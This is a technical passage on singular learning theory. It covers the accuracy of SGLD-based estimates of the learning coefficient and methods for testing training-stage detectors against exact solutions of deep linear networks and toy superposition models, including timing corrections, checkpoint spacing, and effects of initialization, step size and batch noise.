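Preconditioning means giving different weights different step sizes. RMSProp sets these from the gradients, so weights with small gradients can take larger steps while those with large gradients stay stable. Furman and Lau used preconditioning in an earlier experiment on rescaled ReLU networks. Multiplying one layer by α and dividing the previous one by α leaves the network's function and λ unchanged, but makes some directions much steeper than others. Without preconditioning, the sampler would have needed prohibitively small steps. Furman and Lau matched the step sizes to the new scales by hand, and λ̂ stayed constant while α varied over eight orders of magnitude.

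RMSProp also prevents sudden divergence. When a chain enters a steep region, plain SGLD takes a step in proportion to the gradient, which can move it even further out. RMSProp divides by the recent gradient size, so the deterministic part of the step stays bounded, which probably explains much of its tolerance to large step sizes. It helps less with flat directions because it scales each weight's step separately. After a random change of basis, most weights affect both flat and curved directions, so no choice of individual step sizes can separate them completely.

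The method has its own bias. A sampler whose step size depends on its position spends extra time where its steps are small, unless the update includes a correction term, and the benchmark's update has none. Its steps are small where gradients are large, which is also where the loss tends to be high, so omitting the term should raise λ̂. This matches the direction of the errors at generic points, but it may not fully account for them, and it does not explain why the errors were smaller at special points. Hitchcock and Hoogland report the overestimate without explaining it.

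### Ranking and absolute accuracy

A stage detector looks for changes in λ̂, so it can tolerate an error that is the same at every checkpoint. The five-matrix example shows that even a large and uneven error can be harmless. If a chain of 50,000 steps with ε = 7 × 10⁻⁸ picks up only the curved directions, a network with five modes of strength 1 gives these values:

| Modes learned | Exact λ | λ̂ from the unfinished chain |
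|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 12 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The estimates are far too low on the early plateaus, but they rise in the right order, and each step is at least as large as the exact one. They also rise at the last transition, where λ does not change. This estimator would fail an accuracy test but still be useful for detecting stages. Its output is half the number of curved directions, so it should not be reported as a measurement of λ.

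The benchmark measures this property as the order preservation rate, the fraction of pairs of networks with different λ whose estimates have the same order as the exact values. At the larger sizes, the two adaptive samplers ranked the networks well over a wider range of step sizes than the others. They also ranked them well at step sizes too small to give accurate values, as we would expect if an unfinished chain can already put points in the right order.

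Ranking separate networks is easier than ranking the plateaus of one network. The benchmark draws depths and widths at random, so many pairs have very different coefficients. In a single network of ten matrices and width 1,000, learning the first mode raises λ by only 0.16%, from about 275,000 to 275,450. A sampler could rank nearly all pairs in the benchmark correctly and still miss that step. A test for stage detection should therefore also compare special points of neighbouring rank in the same architecture, with the same sampler settings and several random seeds. The scatter between seeds then shows the smallest step in λ that the detector could find.

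### The missing convergence theory

No theorem guarantees that these samplers converge to the right distribution in a deep linear network. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the usual proofs do not apply, because those proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance from some point. With N matrices, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so the gradient can grow as distance to the power 2N − 1. Only a network with a single matrix meets the condition. Earlier results show that the basic Langevin method, which uses full gradients and no rejection step, can diverge when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

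The one-parameter loss L = u⁴ shows how this failure is compatible with good estimates. If we ignore the noise and the confinement, each step multiplies u by 1 − 2εnβu². When u² exceeds 1/(εnβ), the step overshoots zero and leaves u further from it than before, and the chain then diverges. With a million examples and ε = 10⁻⁷, this happens when |u| exceeds about 12, whereas typical samples have |u| of about 0.04. Random noise would eventually push an endless chain past this threshold, but a chain of 50,000 steps that starts at zero is extremely unlikely to reach it.

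The guarantee for λ̂ has a similar gap. Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, proved that the estimator becomes unbiased as the data set grows, provided that the samples come from the exact distribution on a bounded region. In practice the sampler is approximate, and the confinement term makes distant weights less likely without excluding them. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, what determines the region that a chain explores in practice is an open problem. Until someone solves it, a successful test supports an estimator only for chains, depths and kinds of points similar to those in the test.

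## Testing detectors along whole training runs

Even with accurate estimates of λ, a detector can place its boundaries at the wrong times. Measuring those timing errors takes whole training runs.

### How to score the timing

Each checkpoint should include the mode strengths alongside the detector's output. A mode's strength, u, is the dot product of its output pattern with the result of applying the network's overall matrix to its input pattern. In a two-matrix network, ln(u/(s − u)) increases linearly with time, with slope 2s/τ, so two checkpoints during the rise are enough to find the actual run's half-rise time by interpolation.

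This measured half-rise time separates two sources of error. The gap between the calculated and the measured time comes from the run, while the gap between the measured and the detected time comes from the detector. The scoring itself takes five steps:

1. Put the detected times and the half-rise times on the same clock.
2. Pair each detected time with at most one half-rise, and allow a pair only if the two lie within half a transition width of each other.
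3. Choose the pairing with the most pairs. If several tie, take the one with the smallest total error in transition widths.
4. Count unpaired half-rises as misses and unpaired detections as false alarms.
5. For each pair, subtract the half-rise time from the detected time and divide by the transition width of that mode. A negative result means the detector fired early.

Dividing each error by the width of the mode's transition makes errors comparable between modes. In the five-mode example, an error of 0.2 time units is almost half the width for the strongest mode but less than a tenth for the weakest. Modes with equal targets rise together, so they count as one boundary.

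### Each detector marks its own event

Even a perfect detector of the steepest fall in the loss fires 0.16 transition widths before the half-rise of an isolated two-matrix mode. To derive this offset, take τ = 1. The mode's share of the loss then falls at the rate

(s − u) · du/dt = 2u(s − u)².

The derivative of this rate with respect to u is 2(s − u)(s − 3u), so the fall is steepest at u = s/3. From there, u takes ln 2/(2s), or 0.347/s, to reach s/2. With N matrices, the fall is steepest at u = s(N − 1)/(2N − 1). It then precedes u = s/2 by 0.09 widths for three matrices, and this lead approaches zero as depth increases.

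Other detectors have different leads. A change-point method that fits two flat levels to the loss curve puts the boundary where the loss is halfway between them, which is earlier still. Plotting the loss against the logarithm of time moves the steepest point later. For an isolated mode in a two-matrix network, the leads are:

| What the detector marks | Mode strength at that moment | Lead over the half-rise, in widths |
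|---|---|---|
| Steepest fall of the loss | 0.33s | 0.16 |
| Steepest fall against log time (u₀ = 0.001) | about 0.38s | about 0.11 |
| Boundary between two fitted loss levels | 0.29s | 0.20 |
| Mode strength passing 10% of its target | 0.10s | 0.50 |

A detector that counts the rank of the network's map needs a threshold above which a mode counts as present. With a fixed threshold, how early the detector marks a mode depends on the mode. A threshold of 0.5 marks the mode with s = 1 exactly at its half-rise and the mode with s = 5 half a width before its half-rise.

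Detectors that use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, can also be checked against exact values. One example is a two-matrix network with five inputs, five outputs and H hidden units, where H is at least 5. At the saddle where the network has learned its k strongest modes, the Hessian has (5 − k)(H − k) negative eigenvalues. For H = 5, this count falls from 25 to 16, 9, 4, 1 and 0. The count changes at every transition, even in wide networks, where λ stays constant. The most negative eigenvalue is minus the target of the next mode, so its size gives the rate at which the run will leave the saddle.

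The Hessian count fails in deeper networks. With three matrices, all second derivatives vanish at the origin, and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at the later saddles on this path. A Hessian detector could pass a test on a two-matrix network and still find no escape direction at any of these exact saddles in a three-matrix network.

### The error from checkpoint spacing

A detector that compares neighbouring checkpoints can only narrow a boundary down to the interval between two of them. If it reports the midpoint, the error is at most half the spacing, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 times the spacing. To keep the maximum error below a tenth of a transition width, the checkpoints must be no more than a fifth of a width apart. For the mode with s = 5 and a learning rate of 0.001, that means saving the weights at least every 88 steps.

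Logarithmic spacing needs fewer checkpoints than even spacing. Both the half-rise time and the transition width are roughly proportional to 1/s, so if the gap between checkpoints grows in proportion to time, it is a nearly constant fraction of the transition width at each half-rise. In the five-mode example, checkpoints 5% apart in time are 0.08 to 0.10 transition widths apart at each half-rise. Smoothing with an average over the latest m checkpoints adds a systematic delay of about (m − 1)/2 checkpoint intervals, whereas a window centred on each checkpoint blurs the transition without shifting it.

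### Scoring a made-up detector

Suppose a detector marks five boundaries on the two-matrix network with targets 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The detected times below are invented to illustrate the scoring. The last column adds 0.16 widths because a perfect loss-slope detector would be early by that amount.

| Invented detection | Matched mode and half-rise | Error in widths | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
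| 0.80 | s = 5, at 0.85 | −0.12 | +0.04 |
| 1.22 | s = 3, at 1.33 | −0.16 | 0.00 |
| 2.05 | s = 2, at 1.90 | +0.14 | +0.29 |
| 2.60 | None | False alarm | |
| 3.10 | s = 1, at 3.45 | −0.16 | 0.00 |

The detector finds four of the five boundaries, misses the mode with s = 4, and raises one false alarm. Without the correction, its best detections look as wrong as its worst one. The correction is only approximate here because the modes overlap. The two peaks in the slope of the full loss curve are better reference points.

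Evenly spaced marks do almost as well as the detector, which made four matches out of five. Marks at times 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 match three boundaries, with an average error of 0.12 widths, compared with 0.14 for the uncorrected detector. The tolerance windows overlap and together cover every time from 0.63 to 4.55, or 65% of a run of length 6. A score on this network therefore means little without a baseline from evenly spaced or random marks.

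The three-matrix version is a stricter test. Its windows do not overlap and cover only about a third of a run of length 11.

### Following λ̂ through a linear network's training

Furman and Lau tracked λ̂ through the training of linear networks with five inputs, five outputs and hidden layers of equal width H. The target map was 10·diag(1, 2, 3, 4, 5), so the five modes had targets from 10 to 50. They drew 10,000 Gaussian inputs and added no label noise. They initialized the weights from a normal distribution with variance H^(−1.5), following Jacot and colleagues, and trained by stochastic gradient descent without momentum.

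Furman and Lau ran SGLD for 100 steps around the current weights at regular intervals during training, with a step size of 10⁻⁶, γ = 1 and batches of 128. For sampling, they replaced the training labels with the network's own outputs. λ̂ rose whenever the training loss dropped. They conclude that λ̂ quickly detects a move to a different saddle, but add that the loss and the nuclear norm (the sum of the map's singular values) already show these moves directly.

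The theory predicts no such rise in λ for wide networks. When every hidden layer has at least ten units, λ is 12.5 at every saddle of this task. Jacot and colleagues found that plateaus grow longer with width with this kind of initialization, so λ should stay constant in the runs that show the stages most clearly.

Short chains can explain the rise. With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086. If the loss is half the squared error, a 100-step chain covers a fraction 1 − e^(−0.109h) of the full contribution from a direction with curvature h. In a two-matrix network with k learned modes, 10k − k² directions change the output at first order. Each involves a pair of modes, and its curvature is the sum of their strengths, counting an unlearned mode as zero. These curvatures range from 20 to 100, so 100 steps are enough for almost all of them. The remaining directions are flat at the saddle, and after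 100 steps the chain has barely explored them.

For hidden layers of 100 units, this calculation gives the following values at the exact saddles:

| Modes learned | Exact λ | λ̂ at the end of a 100-step chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 12.4 |

The flat directions at the origin would need at least 3,000 steps to contribute their share. The tests at fixed weights used much longer chains, which would have provided enough steps.

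Another possible cause is the finite resolution of λ̂, which could produce a rise even after the chain has spread out. This effect should be small when the hidden layer has many more than ten units. Each of the 25 entries of the output matrix then depends on many weights and contributes about 1/2 once the chain has spread out, for a total of about 12.5. Repeating the run with chains of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps would separate the two causes, because a rise caused by short chains should flatten as the chains lengthen.

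As in the five-matrix example, an unfinished chain can still give a useful signal of the training stage, here even in wide networks where the exact λ stays constant. But the experiment does not show that λ̂ followed λ, and a detector built on λ̂ would depend on the chain length.

The λ̂ detector's timing would also depend on the mode. If the modes are well separated, λ̂ completes half of its first rise when the strongest mode has a strength of about 6, compared with its target of 50. This is roughly 0.4 transition widths before the mode's own half-rise. For the weakest mode, the lead is about 0.2 widths. A scoring rule for this detector therefore needs a separate correction for each transition, calculated from the sampler's settings.

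Furman and Lau present their results as plots, without a rule for placing boundaries or a calculated time for each transition. The plots support a claim about order and direction, but they don't measure timing error.

### Gradient descent on the toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues ran two sets of training experiments on the six-feature toy model. In the first, they started near a square critical point, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Starting near a square made early visits to high-loss critical points more likely. They trained on 1,000 examples for 4,500 epochs, with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. In the second, they started 400 runs from posterior samples drawn with only 100 examples and trained each for 5,000 epochs.

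In both sets, the plateaus occurred at the losses of known critical points, and plateaus with lower loss had a higher λ̂. The longest sequence of transitions began at a square with two positive biases and one dead corner, and ended at the pentagon with a positive sixth bias:

| Plateau | Exact loss | Exact λ | λ̂ (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, two positive biases, one dead corner | 0.1528 | Not known | 4.1 (0.7) |
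| Square, one positive bias | 0.1042 | Not known | 5.8 (1.5) |
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon, one positive bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |

The estimates in the table come from separate, longer chains at the critical points, not from the training runs. Exact values are known for two of the estimates, which are 10% and 17% too high. The rises of about 2 between plateaus are hardly larger than the scatter, so a single estimate at one checkpoint is not enough to identify a plateau.

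Each transition between squares removes one dead corner and one positive bias, which lowers the loss by exactly 7/144 (about 0.0486). The feature with the positive bias probably grows an arrow and takes the dead corner's place. For a detector test, the expected size of the drop is known, as are the loss levels before and after it.

Transitions were uncommon in the first set. Chen and colleagues show seven further runs, the only ones among 30 random seeds that had a transition. The others are useful as controls, since a detector that reports boundaries in them is probably responding to noise. The move from the pentagon to the hexagon never appeared in training, so a detector should not lose points for failing to report it, though Chen and colleagues suggest that the move may happen with a very low probability per step.

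The negative estimates at the most degenerate squares arose during these training runs, when the sampler moved to a region of lower loss. Chen and colleagues could avoid this in the separate chains by choosing a step size for each group of critical points and discarding any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. Those step sizes were 20 to 2,000 times smaller than the 0.001 used along the training runs. They kept one setting during training because nobody can know in advance which critical point a run will reach.

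Every practical detector has this problem. The estimates still ranked the critical points correctly, so a detector based on rises in the estimate could use them, but one that discards negative values as errors would miss the early stages. Relabelling the data, as Furman and Lau do, would prevent negative values, but the estimate would then measure how far the weights can move without changing the network's function, rather than how far they can move without raising the task loss.

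The toy model has no exact transition times under gradient descent, so a test has to bracket each transition between two checkpoints. The tester calculates the closed-form loss at every checkpoint, then finds the last checkpoint near one polygon and the first near the next. The detector passes if it places its boundary between them. Chen and colleagues measured λ̂ every 30 epochs and smoothed it over six measurements, a window of 180 epochs, or 4% of the run. Their plots can therefore show that λ̂ and the loss change together only to within about 180 epochs.

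### Peaks and sign changes in data influence

A detector can also track how training examples affect one another. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) define one example's influence on another by how giving the first more weight in training affects the second. They estimate this influence by sampling network parameters near a checkpoint and measuring how the losses on the two examples vary together.

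They tested this in a two-matrix linear network with 50 hidden units. The network had to map eight objects, such as a dog, a sparrow and a pine, to 15 features that form a hierarchy. It first learned to tell animals from plants, then finer groups such as mammals and birds, and finally individual objects. The dog example's influence on the other examples peaked as the network began to learn a new level, and it changed sign between levels.

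Two objects are enough to show why the sign changes. Suppose they agree in a strong mode with target s₁ and differ in a weaker mode with target s₂. A small training step on one object changes the loss on the other in proportion to

−[(s₁ − u₁)² − (s₂ − u₂)²](u₁ − u₂).

Early in training, the strong mode has more left to learn than the weak one, so the bracket is positive and the step lowers the other object's loss. Once the strong mode's remaining error falls below the weak mode's, the bracket becomes negative and the same step raises that loss. If the weak mode has barely moved by then, the sign changes when u₁ is about s₁ − s₂. This is the half-rise of the strong mode if s₁ is twice s₂, but a different moment for other targets. A detector based on sign changes therefore has a lead or lag that depends on the task.

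Lee and colleagues derive the influence over the whole run from the mode strengths. Giving one example more weight slightly changes the singular values and patterns of Σyx, and they insert these changes into the S-shaped learning curves. They hold the input variances fixed, although extra weight on an example changes those too. The approximation should be most accurate early in each rise, when the input variance hardly affects the growth rate.

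They checked the result by retraining without one object, and found a similar pattern over time. They also tried removing the dog example for only 100 epochs, with starting points 200 epochs apart. The loss on the cat example changed most when they removed the dog around epoch 3,000, which hurt learning, and around epoch 6,000, which helped. These times matched the two peaks in influence. For the sparrow, which shares only the broader category with the dog, the most sensitive period came earlier.

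The removal experiment is the strongest part of this evidence because it shows that timing affects what the network learns. The match between sampled influence and full retraining is less independent. Lee and colleagues first narrowed the sampler's settings by comparing λ̂ with its known values, but their main plot uses the settings that gave the best correlation with the retraining results.

Their explanation for the peaks also fits the sampler poorly. In the Bayesian argument, influence peaks when the posterior is split evenly between two stages, because the losses of both examples then change together as the weights switch from one stage to the other. But the sampler in the main experiment had γ = 5,000, which keeps most weights within a few hundredths of their checkpoint values, probably too close to reach another stage. The measured peaks more likely come from changes in the loss around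 a single stage, as in the calculation with two objects.

Of the published tests on solved models discussed here, this one comes closest to numerical timing, since it gives the epochs of two peaks and confirms them to within about 100 epochs. It does not compare them with calculated half-rise times, but that comparison would be easy to add. The 15 features fit a tree with 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 nodes, and if each feature marks one node, the singular values are √15, √7, √3 and 1. With the test's random initial weights, which had a standard deviation of 0.001, the half-rise times should be in the ratio of about 1 : 1.4 : 2.1 : 3.4. Several of the eight modes have equal targets, so a detector should report four boundaries.

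### When a conclusion depends on the detector

An inaccurate detector can also distort research that uses its output as data. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the time between two transitions depends exponentially on the change in free energy, by analogy with the Arrhenius law for chemical reaction rates. The test used 60 toy models of superposition, each trained for 4,500 iterations, with λ̂ measured at 100 checkpoints.

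Lakkapragada found the transitions by smoothing the training loss over about ten steps and marking each segment in which it fell by at least 10% of the total decrease. The fitted line between free-energy change and log transition time sloped upwards with this detector, but downwards with a simpler one that didn't use smoothing. The transition times also formed three clusters, which Lakkapragada suspects came partly from the detection method. Lakkapragada calls the experiment inconclusive.

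A 10% threshold would miss the last transition in every run that follows the longest sequence Chen and colleagues observed. From the exact losses, the total decrease in that sequence is 0.091, and the last transition, from the pentagon to its variant with a positive bias, accounts for only 7.6% of it. The threshold would also give the wrong interval between stages and the wrong free-energy change, causing errors on both axes of the plot.

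A deep linear network offers a cleaner test of the hypothesis because its transition times do not depend on a detector. In the two-matrix example, the half-rises of the modes with targets 2 and 1 are 1.55 time units apart at u₀ = 0.001 and 3.28 apart at u₀ = 10⁻⁶. The saddles, their losses and their learning coefficients are the same in both cases. The interval therefore more than doubles with no change in the free-energy difference, so the proposed relationship could hold at most among runs with the same initial scale.

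## When a training run departs from the exact solution

If the measured half-rise time of a mode differs from the calculated one, the training run, not the detector, has broken an assumption behind the formula. The exact transition widths and detector leads may then no longer apply, so it is worth finding the cause. Four versions of the same half-rise time narrow it down:

1. The formula's value.
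2. The value from integrating the gradient flow equations for W₁ and W₂ numerically, with the run's actual starting weights and its actual Σxx and Σyx.
3. The value from gradient descent on the full data set, with the run's step size.
4. The value in the run itself.

If the integration differs from the formula, the cause is the starting weights or the data. If full-batch gradient descent differs from the integration, the steps are too large. If only the training run differs, the cause is batch noise.

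Numerical integration is the safest reference because it does not require alignment, balance or whitening. It has to use the full matrix equations, since the scalar equation for one mode omits the competition between modes. The 5-5-5 network has 50 coupled equations, which a laptop can solve almost instantly.

### Random starting weights

When the weights start at random, the modes share hidden directions, and a mode's starting strength a·b can be negative, in which case the formula gives no answer. As with two unequal single weights, replacing u₀ with the squared length of the average c = (a + b)/2 works better.

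With 100 hidden units and weights of standard deviation 0.01, a·b is typically about 0.001 in size and can have either sign, while the squared length of c is about 0.005. Using 0.001 instead of 0.005 in the formula puts the half-rise 0.37 transition widths too late.

Weaker modes need another correction because, after the network learns a strong mode, a weaker one can grow only in hidden directions that the strong mode does not use. The closed-form solution for two matrices implies that, for well-separated modes, u₀ is the squared length of the part of c perpendicular to the c vectors of all stronger modes. This hardly matters for five modes in a layer of 100 units, but in a layer of five units the fifth mode has only one direction left. Its half-rise comes on average 0.6 widths later than a prediction from the full length of c, with a standard deviation of half a width across random seeds.

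In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) calculate how the network's singular vectors turn towards those of the task. They start the second matrix at zero and give the hidden units random, mutually orthogonal input weight vectors, each with squared length 2ρ. The hidden layer is narrower than the input. For small ρ, training has two phases. In the first, whose length does not depend on ρ, the singular vectors align with the task while the loss and the mode strengths stay close to their starting values. In the second, a mode with target s appears at about time ln(1/ρ)/(2s).

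In their simulations with 500 inputs, the alignment curves for different values of ρ fall onto one curve in ordinary time, but the loss curves do so only when time is divided by ln(1/ρ). A detector that tracks directions, for example by comparing hidden representations, could therefore fire while the loss is still flat, because it would be detecting alignment, which is a real event but not a half-rise.

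The alignment is silent only if it finishes before the modes rise. Martin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the directions of the k strongest modes shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2Δt), up to a constant, where Δ is the gap between the targets of modes k and k + 1. At t = 0.85, when the strongest mode in the five-mode example has risen halfway, e^(−2Δt) is still 0.18 for targets of 5 and 4, but only 0.014 for targets of 5 and 2.5.

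The stages can disappear in large networks. If the input, hidden and output dimensions grow in proportion and the task's singular values fill a continuous range, the separate jumps merge into a continuous progression from larger to smaller singular values. At time t, the network has learned every singular value above ln(1/ρ)/(2t) and none below it, until it runs out of hidden units. Such a task has no discrete boundaries, so it is unsuitable for counting how many a detector misses.

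A tester can avoid the alignment phase without knowing the task's modes. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, W₂ can start at zero and W₁ at √(2ρ) times a matrix with orthonormal columns. W₁ᵀW₁ is then 2ρ times the identity, so the product W₂W₁ starts to grow in exactly the task's directions. Each mode behaves like one with a balanced start at u₀ = ρ/2.

This recipe applies to networks with two weight matrices. For deeper networks with one output, Martin and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which alignment still came before growth, but no longer on a separate timescale. Nobody has rigorously worked out the order of alignment and growth in deeper networks, so a test that starts one from random weights should take its times from numerical integration.

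### Large or unbalanced starting weights

Let g be the difference b² − a² between the squared lengths of a mode's two vectors. Gradient flow conserves g, and for an aligned mode with τ = 1 the growth equation becomes

du/dt = √(4u² + g²)·(s − u).

When g is close to zero, this is the earlier equation 2u(s − u). When |g| is much larger than 2s, it is close to |g|(s − u), so every mode approaches its target exponentially at the same rate. The order of learning then disappears. Starting with a = 0 and b² = g gives these half-rise times:

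| Imbalance g | Half-rise for s = 5 | Half-rise for s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.85 | 3.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.034 | 0.035 |

A strong imbalance between the layers' weights moves all the boundaries earlier, and those of the weak modes move the most. The loss starts falling at the first step instead of after a plateau. For a single mode, the best check is to plot ln(u/(s − u)) against time. The plot is normally a straight line, but a strong imbalance makes it steeper at first.

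Large balanced initial weights cause a different problem because a mode that starts above s/2 never has a half-rise. As the initial weights grow, this happens to weak modes first. At u₀ = 0.6, the mode with target 1 has no boundary to detect, while the mode with target 5 still has one at t = 0.2.

An imbalance can also add a late change that the equation for an aligned mode does not predict. Dominé and colleagues studied networks that narrow from input to output and start with a first matrix much larger than the second. These networks at first learn while their internal representations stay almost fixed. The representations change later because no combination of the first matrix's initial features solves the task, so that matrix eventually has to turn. A detector that marks this late change has detected a real change in the network.

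The exact solution of Dominé and colleagues can replace numerical integration in some of these cases. It allows misaligned weights, but requires whitened inputs, the same g in every hidden direction, and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. Its basic form contains growing exponentials that become numerically unstable at long times. Dominé and colleagues also give a version with only decaying exponentials, which works only if a certain matrix built from the starting weights is invertible.

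### Correlated inputs and nearly equal targets

Like unequal variances, correlations between the inputs hardly affect the first escape from small weights, but they can completely change the later stages. Martin and colleagues note that the order of learning may then depend on the path of training.

For example, suppose two inputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, and Σyx is diagonal with entries 2 and 1. The naive calculation predicts two modes, one per input, with targets 2 and 1. If the starting weights are small enough, the network still visits a rank-1 saddle first, but the weight from the second input to the second output is already 4.6 there, close to its final value of 5.3. A tester who tracked that weight would record the second mode's half-rise during the first transition. The first transition also removes 97% of the loss that training can remove, so the real second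 boundary is easy to miss.

The next escape is faster than the naive calculation predicts. Its rate is the largest singular value of the correlation that the network has not yet learned, Σyx − W₂W₁Σxx. Here that value is 1.24, while the naive calculation gives 1. The naive calculation never overestimates the escape rate. At a saddle of rank k, it uses the (k + 1)-th singular value of Σyx, and subtracting a matrix of rank k from Σyx cannot make the largest singular value smaller than that.

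Whitening removes the problem, but it has to use the actual sample. For 1,000 random inputs with five independent components of variance 1, the eigenvalues of the sample Σxx typically range from about 0.86 to 1.15. If the labels come from a fixed matrix, the singular values of Σyx shift by up to a similar amount, and so do the learning times. The tester should whiten the sample, recalculate Σyx and then compute the targets. If whitening is not possible, the tester should take boundaries from the integrated loss curve or the rank of the learned map, because the strength of a single mode can cross its halfway point at the wrong transition.

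Nearly equal targets cause trouble even with whitened inputs. For targets of 5 and 4.9, the alignment factor is e^(−0.2t), so both modes finish rising long before their directions separate. Small changes in the data can also rotate the two singular vectors into each other. The logged network directions then mix the two target patterns and differ between seeds. As with equal targets, the tester should count the pair as a single boundary and measure the subspace that the two modes span.

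### Steps that are too large

Below the stability limit, finite steps delay the boundary. While a mode is small, each step multiplies its weights by 1 + ηs, which is less than the factor e^(ηs) of gradient flow. For two matrices and a balanced start, the delay of the half-rise is, to first order in η,

(η/4)·ln(s/(8u₀)).

With s = 5 and u₀ = 0.001, the delay is 0.004 transition widths at η = 0.001, 0.07 at η = 0.02 and 0.37 at η = 0.1. Halving the step size should halve the delay in flow time, which makes this cause easy to confirm.

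Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, exceeds 2/η. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) shows that the sharpness at a balanced minimum of an N-matrix network is N·s^(2−2/N), where s is the strongest target. For s = 5, the step size must therefore stay below 0.2 with two matrices and 0.078 with three. In the edge-of-stability regime, the sharpness hovers around 2/η.

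A run can look normal at first and become unstable later, because sharpness rises as the network learns. In one three-matrix example from Ghosh and colleagues, the loss jumped between saddles and then began to oscillate. The sharpness reached the limit after the run escaped the first saddle. They found that as the step size increases further, the period of the oscillation doubles repeatedly until the oscillation becomes chaotic.

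In the two-matrix five-mode example, a step size of 0.24 is too large only for the strongest mode. This mode eventually alternates between about 2.7 and 6.5 on successive steps instead of settling at 5. A detector that looks for slopes in the loss would fire repeatedly. But if the run saves a checkpoint every ten steps, the checkpoints always record the same one of these two values, so the mode seems to have settled at the wrong value. Occasionally saving checkpoints on two consecutive steps reveals the oscillation.

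With large steps, the imbalance between layers is also no longer conserved. Ghosh and colleagues prove that just beyond the limit, and for small enough starting weights, the difference in squared weight between layers shrinks at every step. In a two-weight example with target 5, steps slightly below the limit reduced the imbalance until the oscillations stopped, while steps beyond the limit drove it to zero. A change in g in the logs is therefore another sign that the gradient flow solution no longer applies.

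### Rounding error at a saddle

A simulated run can escape a saddle that the exact solution never leaves. Dominé and colleagues describe this in reversal learning, where a trained network has to learn the opposite of its old task. In a balanced network, each mode then starts with b = −a, so its average vector c is zero. Under gradient flow, the mode's strength rises from −s towards zero but never exceeds it. In the simulations they discuss, numerical imprecision lets the run escape, although learning slows drastically near the saddle.

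Rounding errors give c a tiny nonzero value, which then grows roughly as e^(st), as any small initial value does. The relative rounding error is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision, so the escape takes a flow time of roughly 17/s in single precision and 37/s in double. These times differ by about 20/s, or nine transition widths, so repeating the run at the other precision shows whether rounding caused the escape.

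Some simulations do not escape this way. If all weights are exactly zero, every gradient is zero and the weights never change. A simulation with two scalar weights can also preserve b = −a exactly, because the rounding errors in the two weights are equal and opposite. In a larger network, each mode is spread over many weights, whose rounding errors do not cancel.

This matters most for control runs that are supposed to contain no boundary. A run held at a saddle by an exact symmetry is a poor control, because its escape time depends on the number format and perhaps on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Starting a run at a known small distance from the saddle gives a reproducible boundary. A small nonzero imbalance g also works, because the mode then passes through u = 0 without stopping under the growth equation.

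### Noise from random batches

Corlouer and colleagues studied batch noise using a linear teacher, a fixed matrix that produces labels from random Gaussian inputs. The input components were uncorrelated and had variance 1, and each training step used a fresh batch. They approximated training by a stochastic differential equation, which adds random motion to gradient flow, and reduced it to one equation per mode for aligned and balanced weights. They then compared the reduced equations with training runs whose weights were neither exactly aligned nor exactly balanced.

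The size of the random motion depends on the stage of learning. Without errors in the labels, the variance that a mode's strength gains per unit of time is

D = (2η/B)·N²·(s − u)²·u^(4(N−1)/N),

where B is the batch size and N the number of matrices. Noise vanishes both at u = 0 and at u = s. It therefore cannot push a mode out of a saddle from exactly zero, and it dies out once the network has learned the mode.

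In between, D has a single peak. Corlouer and colleagues observed this peak before each mode reached its full strength. The formula puts it at u = s/2, the half-rise, for two matrices and at 0.6s for four. A detector that follows the noise along known modes would therefore need no timing correction on a two-matrix network. Label noise can remove the peak. With two matrices, it does so when its standard deviation exceeds s/2, so the weakest modes lose their peaks first.

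Batch noise delays the modes without changing their order, and for a single small mode of a two-matrix network, a short calculation gives the expected size of the delay. Finite steps and noise together lower the growth rate of ln u from 2s to about

2s − ηs²(1 + 2/B).

With 20 examples per batch, noise increases the slowing from finite steps by only a tenth. Timing can vary between runs by more than the average delay. For s = 5, u₀ = 0.001 and η = 0.001, the half-rise time varies by about 0.09 transition widths with one example per batch and 0.02 with 20.

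Corlouer and colleagues report a much larger gap in another comparison. Real stochastic gradient descent took 200 time units to learn all modes, while the simulated stochastic equation took 30. Both contain batch noise, so noise alone cannot explain the difference. Possible causes include the discrete steps of gradient descent, the simulation's own time steps, or a mismatch between the two time scales. The stochastic equation reproduced the order in which the modes were learned and the position of the noise peaks, but it is not reliable for exact times. To measure the effect of noise, a tester should repeat the run with several batch orders from the same starting weights and compare the average with full-batch gradient descent.

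Label noise also keeps the learned modes fluctuating. For two matrices, the variance of u after learning is about ηsσ²/B, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. A detector of flat stretches therefore needs a tolerance larger than these fluctuations.

### Transitions that need noise

In all the linear-network transitions above, the loss can fall without the help of noise. Noise can also carry a run out of a minimum and over a barrier, and then the escape time is random. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, calculate its mean. A well is the region around a connected set of zero-loss weights, and singular wells include those whose flat directions change from point to point. Their formula is

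mean escape time ≈ C · T^(λ − d/2) · (ln 1/T)^(θ−1) · e^(h/T).

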